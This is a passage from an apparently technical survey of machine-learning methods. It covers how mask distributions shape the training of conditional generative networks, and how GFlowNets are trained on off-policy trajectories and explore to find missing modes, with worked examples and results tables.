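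This loop can run on real data without a simulator, as long as the records include every variable anyone will ask about. *Conditional Mean Flows* (2026) proves, for one type of generative network, that ideal training gives the correct distribution for every mask that has a positive probability of being drawn. The proof assumes that the designer draws the mask independently of the data.

If the mask depends on the values it hides, the network can learn the wrong probabilities. Suppose the designer hides the sprinkler's status on 90 percent of the days when it ran, but on only 30 percent of the others. This triples the odds that the sprinkler ran on a day when its status is hidden. When the grass is wet, the network then learns to give a probability of 0.62 that the sprinkler ran, instead of 0.35. A mask can safely depend on the values it leaves visible, just as training weights can depend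 on the data. In real data, whether a value is missing often depends on the value itself, as when people with high incomes skip a question about income. A network trained with independent masks doesn't use the fact that a value is missing as evidence about that value.

### How many variables to hide

The simplest way to choose a mask is to flip a fair coin for each variable. With 20 variables, this makes all 1,048,576 masks equally likely, but only 211 of them have two or fewer observed variables. An alternative is to draw the number of observed variables uniformly from 0 to 20 and then pick that many variables at random.

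| Variables observed | Share of masks, coin flips | Share of masks, uniform number |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.02% | 14.3% |
| 3–7 | 13.1% | 23.8% |
| 8–12 | 73.7% | 23.8% |
| 13–17 | 13.1% | 23.8% |
| 18–20 | 0.02% | 14.3% |

In a million training examples, flipping a coin for each variable produces about 200 with at most two variables observed, while drawing the number of observed variables uniformly produces 143,000. A network trained with the uniform draw would therefore work much better for someone who knows only one or two facts. It would get less practice on queries with about half the variables observed, because any particular mask with ten observed variables has a probability of one in 3.9 million, down from about one in a million with coin flips.

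The uniform number also suits networks that generate a complete example one variable at a time in random order, since this uses each amount of evidence exactly once. Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, analyse masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in hidden words. For a text of L words, the loss gives each pair of a mask M and a hidden position the weight

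1 / ( L · C(L − 1, |M| − 1) )

where |M| is the number of hidden words and C counts combinations. The denominator is also the number of such pairs for that mask size, so every size has the same total weight.

### Query training

Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and George (2019), in *Learning undirected models via query training*, built a network around an undirected graphical model. Such a model specifies how much connected variables, such as neighbouring pixels, tend to agree, but not which causes which. Fitting one in the usual way requires the same kind of intractable sum as exact inference.

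Belief propagation, a standard way to approximate the answers to queries, repeatedly passes numerical messages between connected variables. The message from variable i to variable j in round n is

m_ij^(n) = f_θij ( θ_i + u_i + Σ_{k≠j} m_ki^(n−1) )

where u_i carries the evidence about i, θ_i is that variable's own parameter, and f depends on the strength of the connection. If the mask hides i, u_i is uninformative. The answers are exact when the connections form a tree but only approximate when they contain loops.

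Query training treats a fixed number of rounds as the layers of a neural network, all with the same parameters. It then adjusts those parameters to improve the final answers, using the loss

L(θ, T) = E_{v, q} [ CE_q(v, v̂) ]

Here v is an example from the data, q is a random mask and v̂ is the network's prediction. CE_q is the log loss on the variables that q hides, and T is a learned setting that affects how the network combines messages. The learned parameters need not model the data well, because they can compensate for the errors of belief propagation.

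The main test used nine datasets of yes-or-no variables and ten rounds of messages. Each variable had a 50 percent chance of being observed, in both training and testing. The graphical model was a restricted Boltzmann machine, which connects the data to one layer of hidden units. The comparison methods, persistent contrastive divergence (PCD) and AdVIL, fit the same model to complete examples and need a separate inference procedure to answer queries. The table gives the loss per predicted variable, where always predicting 50 percent scores 1. For PCD and AdVIL, it shows the result from the better of two inference procedures.

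| Dataset | PCD | AdVIL | Query training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.167 |
| Connect-4 | 0.285 | 0.238 | 0.148 |
| Digits | 0.516 | 0.493 | 0.472 |
| DNA | 0.763 | 0.778 | 0.766 |
| Mushrooms | 0.159 | 0.192 | 0.124 |
| NIPS | 0.801 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
| OCR | 0.427 | 0.470 | 0.377 |
| RCV1 | 0.457 | 0.475 | 0.452 |
| Web | 0.140 | 0.142 | 0.133 |

Query training was best on eight of the nine datasets, with improvements ranging from about 1 percent on NIPS and RCV1 to 38 percent on Connect-4. *Query Training* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lehrach and colleagues, 2020) repeated the test with a second layer of hidden units. Query training again beat AdVIL on every dataset except DNA, where AdVIL's score of 0.560 was better than query training's 0.765. Query training's scores hardly changed with the extra layer, so the layer neither helped nor hurt inference.

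The test masks were drawn by the same coin-flip procedure as the training masks, so they differed only in their details. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues present the results as generalization to new queries because almost every test mask was new to the network. A harder test used 560-pixel photographs of a face. Training masks left about 280 scattered pixels visible, while the test hid a single 5×5 block and left 535 visible. The loss was 1.493 for query training, 1.525 for AdVIL and 1.889 for a model that treats pixels as independent. On coin-flip masks, the losses were 1.503, 1.542 and 1.909, so query training kept most of its lead on a very different kind of query.

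### Query overfitting

When there are many variables, training can include only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues see reason to hope that this is enough, though they don't guarantee it, because the data needed should scale with the number of parameters rather than the number of possible queries. For 20 yes-or-no variables, a model with one parameter for each variable and each pair has only 210 parameters.

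The argument needs a single parameter setting that works for all queries. Belief propagation provides some evidence that one exists, because it answers many queries reasonably well with the parameters of a correct model. But the best setting can differ between queries. The correct parameters give exact answers when the unobserved variables form a tree, but with no evidence, a model with loops may need different parameters to offset the errors of belief propagation. A compromise between these settings depends on how often each query appears, as it did for queries A and B.

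The training queries must also reveal the parameters. An older method, pseudo-likelihood, always hides exactly one variable, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues describe how it can fail. Suppose a, b and z are yes-or-no variables, where b agrees with a 99 percent of the time and z agrees with a 70 percent of the time. Each value of a is equally likely, and b and z are related only through a. When b is visible, using z reduces the average loss on a by only 0.003 nats. When b is hidden, z reduces it by 0.082 nats, about 25 times as much. Training that never hides a and b together therefore provides only a weak signal for learning how z relates to a, and the network predicts a poorly when b is missing in use.

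Both papers warn of "query overfitting" and say that training queries must come from the same distribution as test queries. The 2020 paper recommends coin flips when the test distribution is unknown, and predicts that accuracy will fall as test queries depart from the training ones. The argument about parameters therefore explains how a network can learn from a small sample of masks, but it gives no reason to expect accuracy on kinds of query that the sample leaves out. The argument is also weaker for general-purpose networks, which have many more parameters and no single graphical model behind their answers.

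### Masks in other models

In *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning*, Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov (2018) let the user set the mask distribution because no model can be equally accurate for every mask. They advise giving every mask some probability unless the model will only serve particular kinds of query. Their model, VAEAC, infers a hidden code from the observed variables and uses it to generate all the missing ones at once. If the training data have gaps, it treats the missing values as unobserved and leaves them out of the training loss.

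VAEAC needs training masks similar to the ones it will be used with, though Ivanov and colleagues do not consider this a strict limitation. They trained it to fill in faces with random rectangles missing, then tested it on six fixed regions such as the eyes. Training on only those six regions would have improved the results slightly.

Mask mismatch was much more harmful for the Universal Marginalizer, an earlier network that predicts each hidden variable separately. To draw a joint sample, it predicts one variable, adds the result to the evidence and moves on to the next. Suppose every training mask hides exactly 10 of 20 variables, and a user supplies 10 values. The network then has to make predictions with 10 to 19 observed variables, but it was trained only with 10. Ivanov and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch led to unrealistic samples and very low likelihoods on test data.

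The fix adds a step after each mask is drawn, which draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, keeps each hidden variable hidden with probability u, and reveals the rest. Training then includes the intermediate queries. With this change, the Universal Marginalizer had a loss of 41 on images of handwritten digits, compared with 61 for VAEAC, but it took a second to generate 100 samples, while VAEAC took 0.7 milliseconds.

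*All-in-one simulation-based inference* (Gloeckler, Deistler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Simformer, a diffusion model that treats both parameters and data as variables that can be observed or inferred. During training, observed variables keep their true values while hidden ones receive noise, and the network learns to remove the noise. According to *GenSBI* (2026), this approach needs no change to the architecture, but it may need longer training, a larger network or more simulations.

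Nautival and colleagues measured how much accuracy the Simformer loses when it is trained on all conditionals instead of the posterior alone. Its error rose from 0.245 to 0.326 in restoring blurred images, and from 0.537 to 0.795 metres in inferring water depth from waves.

Their own network had lower errors on both tasks (0.111 and 0.329), although its training masks also covered many kinds of query. One in five of these masks gave each variable a random role, and the rest were standard queries such as the posterior and the likelihood. Of the four mixtures they tried on the predator-prey model, the one without random masks gave the most accurate posterior and likelihood, but partial queries then never appeared in training. The accuracy of the likelihood varied most with the mixture, while the priors over parameters and data remained accurate in all four.

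In the wave task, Nautival and colleagues also inferred depth before the whole record had arrived, by assigning the later hours their network's "absent" role. The intervals had close to the correct coverage for the shortest and longest records but were too wide for records of intermediate length. The Simformer has no such role, so it had to generate the later hours and then discard them, and its estimates were overconfident.

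Neural processes apply the same idea to functions, using some points as evidence to predict the values at others. ACE, the network that accepts a histogram of the prior, can also predict parameters. Nautival and colleagues note that ACE's training always includes at least one piece of evidence, so queries without evidence are outside its range. Huang and colleagues explain in their work on ALINE that networks in this family usually predict each target separately but can make joint predictions by feeding each answer back in as evidence. They can then run into the Universal Marginalizer's problem if their training masks don't cover the intermediate queries.

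### Questions of unequal difficulty

Even a well-chosen mask distribution produces some questions that are much harder than others. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard. Kim and colleagues prove, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, that randomly masking some simple data distributions often creates problems that no fast algorithm can solve.

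They found uneven errors in practice too. On data made of random seeds and values computed from them, a masked diffusion model had larger errors on the seeds than on the computed values. On ordinary text, its loss was 3.17 when it predicted words from left to right and 3.25 in random order.

Kim and colleagues improved the results without retraining by changing the order of the questions. At each step, their method fills in the hidden variables with the largest gap between the probabilities of their two most likely values. On Sudoku, a network with 6 million parameters solved 6.9 percent of puzzles when it filled the cells in random order and 89.5 percent with this method. Choosing cells by their highest single probability solved only 18.5 percent, because a cell can have two strong candidates.

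A conventional network with 42 million parameters, which had learned a good order for each training puzzle, solved 87.2 percent of the puzzles. On harder puzzles that required new strategies, the masked model solved 49.9 percent and the conventional one 32.6 percent. Kim and colleagues suggest that the wide range of masks helped the masked model learn more about the puzzles.

This method works when the user wants the whole set of hidden values and doesn't mind the order. It can't help someone who only wants to answer a hard question, such as what a seed's value is given a few of the results computed from it.

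### Contradictory answers

The rules of probability link the answers to different queries. In the sprinkler example, the probability that the sprinkler was on and the grass is wet is 0.184. A user can calculate it by starting with either variable:

p(sprinkler) · p(wet | sprinkler) = 0.2 · 0.92 = 0.184

p(wet) · p(sprinkler | wet) = 0.52 · 0.354 = 0.184

Suppose a network answers 0.2, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.4 to these four queries. Each error adds at most 0.023 nats of loss, but the two products are 0.17 and 0.22, so no joint distribution has all four probabilities.

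This can happen because the loss scores each answer separately. Perfect answers would all agree, but Nautival and colleagues acknowledge that until the answers are perfect, a network's conditionals need not agree with any one joint distribution. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues make the same point about query training, although they expect the loss to bring the two products closer together. Using a single graphical model does not ensure consistency, because belief propagation makes different errors on different queries.

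Contradictory answers matter most when a user combines them. Kim and colleagues show that perfect conditionals generate the same distribution whatever order the variables are generated in, so the large effect of order on Sudoku suggests that the network's answers were far from consistent. A designer could prevent contradictions by fixing one order and deriving every other probability from the resulting joint distribution, but most queries would then require sums over the hidden variables, which amortization is supposed to avoid.

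Comparing the two products is still a useful check, because a disagreement proves that at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answer. Agreement is much weaker evidence. The network that ignores the grass when asked about the sprinkler was perfectly calibrated on average, and it would also pass this check if it ignored the sprinkler when asked about the grass.

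## Training GFlowNets on trajectories from another policy

Training with masks requires complete examples, but training a generative flow network (GFlowNet) requires only a way to score finished answers. The network builds each answer in steps, like a network that fills in one hidden variable at a time, and learns from the scores. The answers used for training can come from its own policy, an old dataset or random choices, so the designer has to decide which ones to use.

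### States, policies and rewards

*Learning GFlowNets From Partial Episodes For Improved Convergence And Stability* (Madan, Rector-Brooks et al., 2023) describes the basic setup. A state is a partly built object, and an action adds to it. A trajectory is the sequence of states from the empty start to a finished object x. The forward policy P_F gives the probability of each next action, and the backward policy P_B gives the probability of each state that could have come before the current one. The reward R(x) is a non-negative score for a finished object. The goal of training is a forward policy that produces each object with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward of all objects.

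If the reward is the prior times the likelihood, this distribution is the posterior. In the sprinkler example, an object is a setting of rain and sprinkler, and the rewards of the four settings given wet grass add up to Z = 0.52. A trained GFlowNet would therefore produce "rain, no sprinkler" with probability 0.288/0.52, or about 0.55. Nobody has to calculate Z beforehand, because the network learns an estimate of it.

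Suppose the network can set the two variables in either order. Two trajectories then lead to each object, and a uniform backward policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The ideal forward policy first sets rain to "yes" with probability 0.35, then sets the sprinkler to "no" with probability 0.79, so this trajectory has a probability of 0.277. The trajectory that sets the sprinkler first has the same probability, so the policy produces this object with a total probability of 0.55.

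The designer of a GFlowNet chooses the training query distribution and the training policy separately. The query distribution determines which conditions the network is trained on, such as wet or dry grass. The training policy determines which trajectories it is trained on for each query. In neural posterior estimation, the two can't be chosen separately, because each simulated dataset comes with the parameters that produced it. With a GFlowNet, the designer could train only on the wet-grass query and still choose freely which explanations to try.

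### Trajectory balance

The most common training loss for complete trajectories is trajectory balance, which Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2022. For a trajectory τ that ends in x, it is

L(τ) = ( log [ Z · P_F(τ) / ( R(x) · P_B(τ | x) ) ] )²

where Z is the network's current estimate of the total. The loss is zero when Z · P_F(τ) = R(x) · P_B(τ | x). In the example, both sides equal 0.144. If this holds for every trajectory, adding up all those that end in x gives Z · P_F(x) = R(x), because the backward probabilities for x sum to 1. The policy then samples x in proportion to its reward.

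Training minimizes the average of L(τ) over trajectories from some training policy π:

E_{τ ~ π} [ L(τ) ]

No term can be negative, and the ideal forward policy makes every term zero, so it minimizes the average for any π that gives every trajectory positive probability. Sequential neural posterior estimation had to correct for its proposal, but in a GFlowNet the reward sets the target, and the training policy only affects how often the network trains on each trajectory. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) note in *GFlowNet Training by Policy Gradients* that, for any sampler, the gradient is an average over the sampled trajectories with no importance weights.

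Madan and colleagues state three conditions for this result. The training policy must give every trajectory nonzero probability (full support), the network must be expressive enough, and the optimization must converge. If the network is too limited to fit every trajectory, the training policy affects the answer, just as the weights on two queries did when the network could output only one number.

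The same balance condition applies to parts of a trajectory. Madan and colleagues use this in a loss called subtrajectory balance, which needs a learned estimate of the flow through each intermediate state. A 10-step trajectory contains 55 such parts, all of which contribute to training. The learned estimates make the gradient less noisy but introduce some bias.

### Zero loss with most of the reward missing

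Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 1 and 98. Each takes one step to build, so the backward policy can be ignored. The network gives A and B a probability of one half each and estimates the total reward, Z, as 2. For both A and B, Z · P_F is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the reward. The loss is therefore zero on every object the policy produces, even though it never produces C, which has 98 percent of the reward.

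Real networks usually give every action at least a tiny probability. If C's probability is one in a million, the result is almost the same:

| Object | Reward | Learned probability | Correct probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C | 98 | 0.000001 | 0.98 | 314 |

The loss on C is very large, but the average loss over the network's own trajectories is only 0.0003. The researcher would notice the error if they knew that the true total is 100, but computing that total requires the intractable sum they wanted to avoid. Wake-sleep training can fail in the same way when an inference network never proposes some explanations.

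Madan and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing a small share ε of uniformly random actions into the policy at each step. With ε = 0.01, about one trajectory in 300 reaches C, and the large loss quickly corrects the network. But this works much less well for long trajectories. If an object requires 20 particular yes-or-no choices, all of which the current policy avoids, the mixture produces it with a probability of about 10^−46. The training policy still has full support, but nobody will ever see that object in training. (Methods that deliberately seek unvisited states try to do better than random actions.)

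### Replay buffers, datasets and backward sampling

A replay buffer stores earlier trajectories so the network can train on them again. The trajectory balance loss allows this because the researcher can recompute P_F with the current parameters and reuse the stored reward. A buffer helps the network keep generating a rare object only after some policy has sampled that object.

Offline training uses only a fixed dataset. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Beyond the Proxy* because new rewards may require costly experiments or human judgments. One option is to train a second network to predict rewards so that the GFlowNet can try objects outside the dataset, but errors in the predicted rewards then affect the policy. Training only on the recorded trajectories avoids those errors, but the policy must then generalize to everything those trajectories don't cover.

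Backward sampling helps when a researcher has an object but doesn't know the steps that built it. The researcher starts from the object and follows the backward policy to the empty state, which gives a complete trajectory. Unlike real observations, simulated queries come with such an object, drawn from the posterior. In the three-object example, that object would be C 98 percent of the time, so training would be unlikely to miss C.

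Chen and colleagues' method, TD-GFN, uses the recorded trajectories to estimate how important each action is. It prunes unpromising actions, then samples backward from recorded objects in proportion to their rewards. The policy's loss uses only recorded rewards, so errors in the importance estimates do not enter it directly.

TD-GFN was tested on a four-dimensional grid of 4,096 objects with 16 high-reward regions. One dataset of 1,500 trajectories came from a policy trained to prefer low rewards and covered only six of the regions. TD-GFN still found all 16, and did so sooner than the other methods. But the regions lie near the corners of a regular grid, so generalizing to a missing one is probably easier here than in most problems.

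A second test used 1,500 recorded trajectories for building molecules. Each trained network generated 5,000 molecules, and the rewards below are averages over its best 100.

| Method | Rewards used in training | Average reward | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain offline GFlowNet | Recorded | 7.198 | 60,300 |
| GFlowNet with a reward predictor | Predicted | 7.281 | 437,350 |
| TD-GFN | Recorded | 7.450 | 27,490 |
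| GFlowNet with unlimited scoring | True | 7.408 | 441,410 |

TD-GFN did about as well as a network with access to the true score of any molecule. But the measure covers only the best samples, so a network that never generated half of the good molecules could still score well. The result is therefore weak evidence that TD-GFN samples molecules with the right probabilities.

Pruning also deliberately removes full support. Chen and colleagues prove that if pruning makes some objects unreachable, the total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event) between the target and the ideal distribution on the remaining objects equals the share of reward lost. The remaining objects keep their correct relative probabilities. Pruning C from the example would correctly leave A and B equally likely, but the total variation distance would be 0.98.

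### When full support is not enough

A training policy can work badly even if it covers everything. In *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, Atanackovic and Bengio (2024) tested this on graphs with up to seven nodes, each in one of two colours. There are 72,296 such graphs, few enough to calculate the learned distribution exactly. The rewards depended on counting the colours, on each node's neighbours of the opposite colour, or on finding groups of connected nodes.

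Training trajectories were sampled backward from finished graphs, which were drawn from a chosen distribution. The distributions included a uniform one, one based on rewards, one that imitated the network's own output, and others that favoured graphs to which the network assigned the wrong probabilities. In one version of the experiment, every graph was available for training.

On the task about neighbours, some of these distributions slowed learning "to a catastrophic degree", but the same networks learned reasonable rewards. A GFlowNet implicitly predicts the reward of a finished state from the flow through that state and the probability of stopping there, so it can predict rewards correctly even when its distribution is wrong. One likely reason is that the probability of reaching a graph is a product over many steps. If the probability of each of 20 steps is 10 percent too high, the trajectory's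 probability is 6.7 times what it should be.

Atanackovic and Bengio also generated trajectories forward, from a mixture of the network's own policy and a uniform policy, which reaches every graph equally often. On the two harder tasks, the network's own policy gave a reasonable distribution. The uniform policy gave the best reward estimates but a poor distribution. They conclude that self-generated training data are ideal, but the evidence is mixed. On the counting task, drawing graphs uniformly or according to their rewards usually worked best among the offline options. Networks also learned the distribution adequately from offline data in separate sequence and grid tasks, though these may have been easier.

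The networks could represent good policies. When Atanackovic and Bengio trained them directly on the correct action probabilities for 90 percent of the states, the networks generalized well to the rest, although those probabilities contained some information about the held-out states because they were computed from the whole graph space. The difficulty therefore seems to come largely from learning through trajectories and final rewards. The full-support theorem does not cover this difficulty because it assumes that optimization succeeds.

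### Bounds on the number of trajectories

Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, tries to calculate how many trajectories training needs. The first bound depends on the worst ratio between the target and the training policy:

D = max_τ P_target(τ) / P_sample(τ)

N = O( D · log(1/δ) / ε² )

Here N is the number of trajectories, ε is the permitted error (unrelated to the share of random actions), and δ is the chance of exceeding it. In the three-object example, sampling uniformly gives D = 2.9. Sampling from the faulty policy in the table gives D = 980,000, and adding 1 percent random actions lowers it to 294. If the policy never produces C, D is infinite. The ratio summarizes how badly a training policy undersamples important trajectories.

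The proof supports a narrower claim than the theorem states. It bounds the error in estimating one gradient with the network's parameters held fixed, so it does not show that training on N trajectories produces an accurate network. It assumes independent trajectories and bounded gradients, and it uses importance weights that ordinary trajectory balance does not need. It also replaces the learned policy with the target in those weights, which is exact only when the two agree.

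Yu also uses a different loss, (Z · P_F / R − 1)², with no logarithm and no backward policy. For the C in the table, this loss is about 1, compared with 314 for the usual loss, and its slope with respect to the log probability of C is about −0.00000004, compared with −35. With Yu's loss, even a training policy that visited C often would barely change the network at first, so we can infer little from the bound about how quickly standard training would recover C.

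A second bound covers the accuracy of the whole network:

N = O( |S| · L · log(|S|/δ) / ε² )

where |S| is the number of states and L is the maximum trajectory length. It assumes that at every stage of training, each state appears in a trajectory with probability at least c/|S| for some constant c. Yu calls the assumptions mild, but this one takes for granted the coverage that the faulty policy lacks. The bound also grows faster than the number of states. Anyone who could afford that many trajectories could usually score every object directly, whereas people use GFlowNets when that is impossible.

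### Training on the network's own trajectories

Another approach is to give up off-policy data and learn as efficiently as possible from the current policy's trajectories. Niu and colleagues show that on these trajectories, minimizing trajectory balance is equivalent to minimizing the reverse divergence between the forward trajectories and the target ones, apart from a term for the error in Z. They apply policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique that makes actions more likely when they lead to better results. A second network estimates the remaining mismatch from each state, which makes the gradients less noisy.

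On a 256 × 256 grid, the policy-gradient methods learned the distribution much better than methods based on balance losses, which used added random actions. On a 128 × 128 grid, the policy-gradient methods reached a final accuracy similar to that of trajectory balance, but faster. The best version on the larger grid also used a backward policy designed to discourage stopping in low-reward areas, so part of its advantage came from knowledge of the problem.

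Reducing noise does not solve the problem of missing objects. The faulty policy has a reverse divergence of 3.9 nats, but it almost never produces C, so the part of the gradient that would raise C's probability is tiny.

*Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training* by Niu, Wu and Qian (2026) allows off-policy data again. Its offline version samples backward from finished objects collected by any policy. The paper also improves the network that estimates the mismatch, which made training more stable on the 256 × 256 grid.

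Niu and colleagues found that extra exploration helped more with finding high rewards than with learning a distribution. In a search among about 4 × 10^18 possible dependency graphs, adding local search around good graphs to their method gave the highest average reward for the best 100 graphs, but those graphs were noticeably less diverse. That might be acceptable to a user who wants one excellent object, but it could leave too narrow a range of explanations for estimating a posterior.

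### Fine-tuning language models

With language models, for example, the designer has to choose both queries and trajectories. In *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (2023), Hu and colleagues used GFlowNet losses to fine-tune a model to sample hidden text. In one task, the model received the beginning and end of a short story and had to supply the missing sentence. The reward was the probability the original language model assigned to the whole story with the generated sentence inserted.

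The collection of stories determined the training queries. Each trajectory built a candidate sentence one word or word fragment at a time. The trajectories came from the current policy, a flattened copy of it and a replay buffer. Text grew only from left to right, so each sentence had a single trajectory and the backward policy needed no training.

The choice of which sentences to try and the choice of which stories to train on can fail separately. If training tries only one type of sentence that fits the ending, the network can miss other good continuations of a familiar story, like the policy that missed C. If the collection contains only domestic stories, the network gets no practice on courtroom dramas, even if training tries every possible sentence for each story.

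Later work made more use of off-policy data to speed up training. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), by Bartoldson and colleagues, runs text generation and training at the same time. Several copies of the model add text to a shared replay buffer, while a separate process trains on samples chosen from it by reward or recency. The trajectory balance loss allows the copies to be slightly out of date. But the buffer contains only text the copies have generated, so training still misses good answers that none of them produce.

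## Exploration methods in GFlowNet training

A GFlowNet can learn from trajectories sampled from any policy, but the loss can't correct the probability of an object that never appears in them. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes how this problem grows during training. The network first finds the modes (separate regions of high reward) that are easy to reach. Further sampling concentrates there, which lowers the loss in those regions and makes the network return to them more often. Exploration methods change the training policy so that it also reaches other modes.

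### Undirected noise

The standard method is uniform mixing, the small share ε of uniformly random actions that Madan and colleagues used. Suppose there are four actions per step, ε is 0.1, and a missing object lies at the end of a single ten-step path. If the network never takes any of the ten actions, each has a probability of 0.1/4, or 0.025. The chance that a trajectory follows the whole path is

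0.025^10 ≈ 10^−16

or about 1 in 10 quadrillion. At a million trajectories per second, finding the object would take more than 300 years on average. Even completely random actions would find it only about once in a million trajectories.

Uniform mixing works much better when the network gives a very low probability to only one of the actions needed to reach the object. If the network gave the right action a probability of 0.5 at each of the other nine steps, about 1 trajectory in 30,000 would reach the object.

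Another method, tempering, flattens the policy by raising each action's probability to the power 1/T, with a temperature T above 1, and rescaling the results so they add up to 1. The table gives the chance of following the ten-step path when the network strongly prefers one wrong action at every step.

| Network's probability for each needed action | Network alone | Uniform mixing, ε = 0.1 | Flattening, T = 2 |
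|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^−20 | 2 × 10^−15 | 8 × 10^−12 |
| 0.000001 | 10^−60 | 10^−16 | 10^−30 |

Flattening does better in the first row because it favours actions to which the network already assigns moderate probability. It does worse in the second row because it keeps more of the network's confidence. Neither method gives a usable chance of finding the object.

Keeping the share of random actions constant also wastes samples late in training. With ε = 0.1, 88 percent of 20-step trajectories contain at least one random action, which can spoil an otherwise good object. A designer can therefore start with a large share and reduce it over time. For example, Deleu uses off-policy training to infer a dependency graph. Someone doing the same could add edges at random at first and rely more on the network as it learns which edges fit the data. If training misses a mode in the early phase,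 however, it will probably keep missing it.

### Thompson sampling

Noise at separate steps rarely produces a long sequence of unusual actions that belong together. Thompson sampling instead keeps several versions of the policy and follows one of them for a whole trajectory. Rector-Brooks, Madan and colleagues (2023), in *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets*, give the network several output layers, called heads, on top of shared layers. Training repeats these steps:

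1. Pick a head at random.
2. Use it to build one complete object, and compute the reward.
3. For each head, decide at random, with a fixed probability, whether to train it on this trajectory.

The heads train on different subsets of the data, and small networks with fixed random weights add variation. The heads should therefore give similar outputs on familiar states and different outputs on unfamiliar ones. They share one backward policy, since separate ones would give each head a different target. In a test with separate backward policies, learning was slower and the final distribution was worse.

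Suppose one head in ten gives each action on the ten-step path a probability of 0.5, and the other heads never take those actions. Picking one head at random and following it for the whole trajectory finds the object about once in 10,000 trajectories. Picking a new head at every step would reduce the probability to 0.05 per action, or about 10^−13 for the path. But if no head favours the path, Thompson sampling is no more likely to find it than ordinary training. This can easily happen, because the heads share most of their layers and much of their data.

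Rector-Brooks and colleagues compared Thompson sampling with on-policy training, flattening, uniform mixing and a novelty bonus. On a 64 × 64 grid with many irregular peaks, Thompson sampling approached the target distribution fastest and varied little across five runs. They measured the L1 distance to the target, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all cells and ranges from 0 to 2. However, they computed it from the last 200,000 states seen in training. If those states came from the training policies, the noisy methods would have scored worse even with a perfect network.

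The second task was to generate sequences of 120 bits, with higher rewards for sequences closer to a hidden list of modes. Thompson sampling found 60 percent more modes than on-policy training, flattening or uniform mixing, and took about 15 percent more computing time.

### Epistemic neural networks

An epistemic neural network produces many versions of a policy from one network by adding a random input z. Muhammad and Lahlou (2025), in *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks*, compute the scores for the next action as

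scores(s, z) = base(s) + learned(h, z) + fixed(h, z)

where s is the current state and h is the base network's internal representation of it. The fixed part has random weights and makes the policy vary with z. Training can adjust the learned part to cancel this variation on familiar states. The algorithm draws z once per trajectory, so a whole trajectory follows one version of the policy. An "enhanced" variant takes the fixed part from one randomly chosen member of an ensemble. The published pseudocode makes this choice again at every step, which would lose some of the consistency that makes Thompson sampling useful.

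The first test used an 8 × 8 grid with a mode near each corner and 100,000 trajectories. Both epistemic versions found all four modes, while on-policy training mostly found those near the starting corner. Scoring every cell directly would have taken far less computation, since training used more than 1,500 trajectories per cell. On a 16 × 16 grid with 32,000 trajectories, the enhanced version again found all four modes, but the basic version did about as badly as on-policy training. Thompson sampling also did poorly with these smaller trajectory budgets, though Muhammad and Lahlou used a simplified version that trains only the selected head.

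The gains were small on larger grids with sparser rewards. After 200,000 trajectories, the reported L1 distance, in units of 10^−5, fell from 40 to 36 on a 64 × 64 grid and from 9.74 to 9.13 on a 128 × 128 grid. These values are so small that they are probably averages over cells. If so, the total distances fell from 1.64 to 1.47 and from 1.60 to 1.50, so every network was still far from the target.

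Muhammad and Lahlou also trained networks to write balanced strings of parentheses, and counted the distinct valid strings among 16,000 samples.

| String length | Possible valid strings | Found without the epistemic part | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,430 | 207 | 260 |
| 24 | 208,012 | 189 | 216 |
| 32 | 35,357,670 | 120 | 135 |

The epistemic part increased the count at every length, but coverage was poor with or without it. A sampler that drew valid strings uniformly would almost certainly have found all 1,430 of the shortest ones.

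### Rewards for novelty

Another group of methods gives the policy a bonus, called an intrinsic reward, for reaching unfamiliar states. A common way to compute it is random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to copy its output on the states visited so far. The second network's error is larger on new states than on familiar ones, so it can serve as the bonus.

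Generative augmented flow networks (GAFN) add such a bonus to the main network's training objective. Sibling-augmented GFlowNets (SA-GFN) leave the main network's target unchanged and train a second policy on a mixture of reward and novelty:

R_explore = ( R(x)^β1 + ( Σ_s bonus(s) )^β2 )^β3

The sum covers the states in the trajectory, and the exponents control the balance between the two parts. The main network then trains on trajectories from both policies, using only the true reward.

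Novelty may have little to do with reward or with the main network's errors. Most of the roughly 10^36 sequences of 120 bits are unfamiliar but of no particular interest. GAFN found far fewer modes than Thompson sampling on that task, and Rector-Brooks and colleagues suggest that its bonus led it into unhelpful regions. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) add in *Avoid What You Know* that the bonus and the reward are not on comparable scales. The second policy may therefore keep visiting regions that the main network has already learned.

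Their alternative, adaptive complementary exploration (ACE), trains the second policy only on objects that the main network produces too rarely. An object x qualifies if

Z · P(x) < α · R(x)

where Z is the main network's estimate of the total reward, P(x) is its probability of producing x, and α is a threshold such as 0.2. In the three-object example, the network had learned A and B but almost never produced C. Only C would qualify, so the second policy's ideal distribution would produce nothing else. It would still have to find C first, although its loss would push it away from A and B. (A related method trains a teacher to seek trajectories with high loss.)

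### Local search

Local search starts from objects the network has already built. *MetaGFN* (Phillips and Cipcigan, 2024) describes a version that undoes part of a trajectory, rebuilds the object with the current policy, and trains on the new trajectory if its reward is higher.

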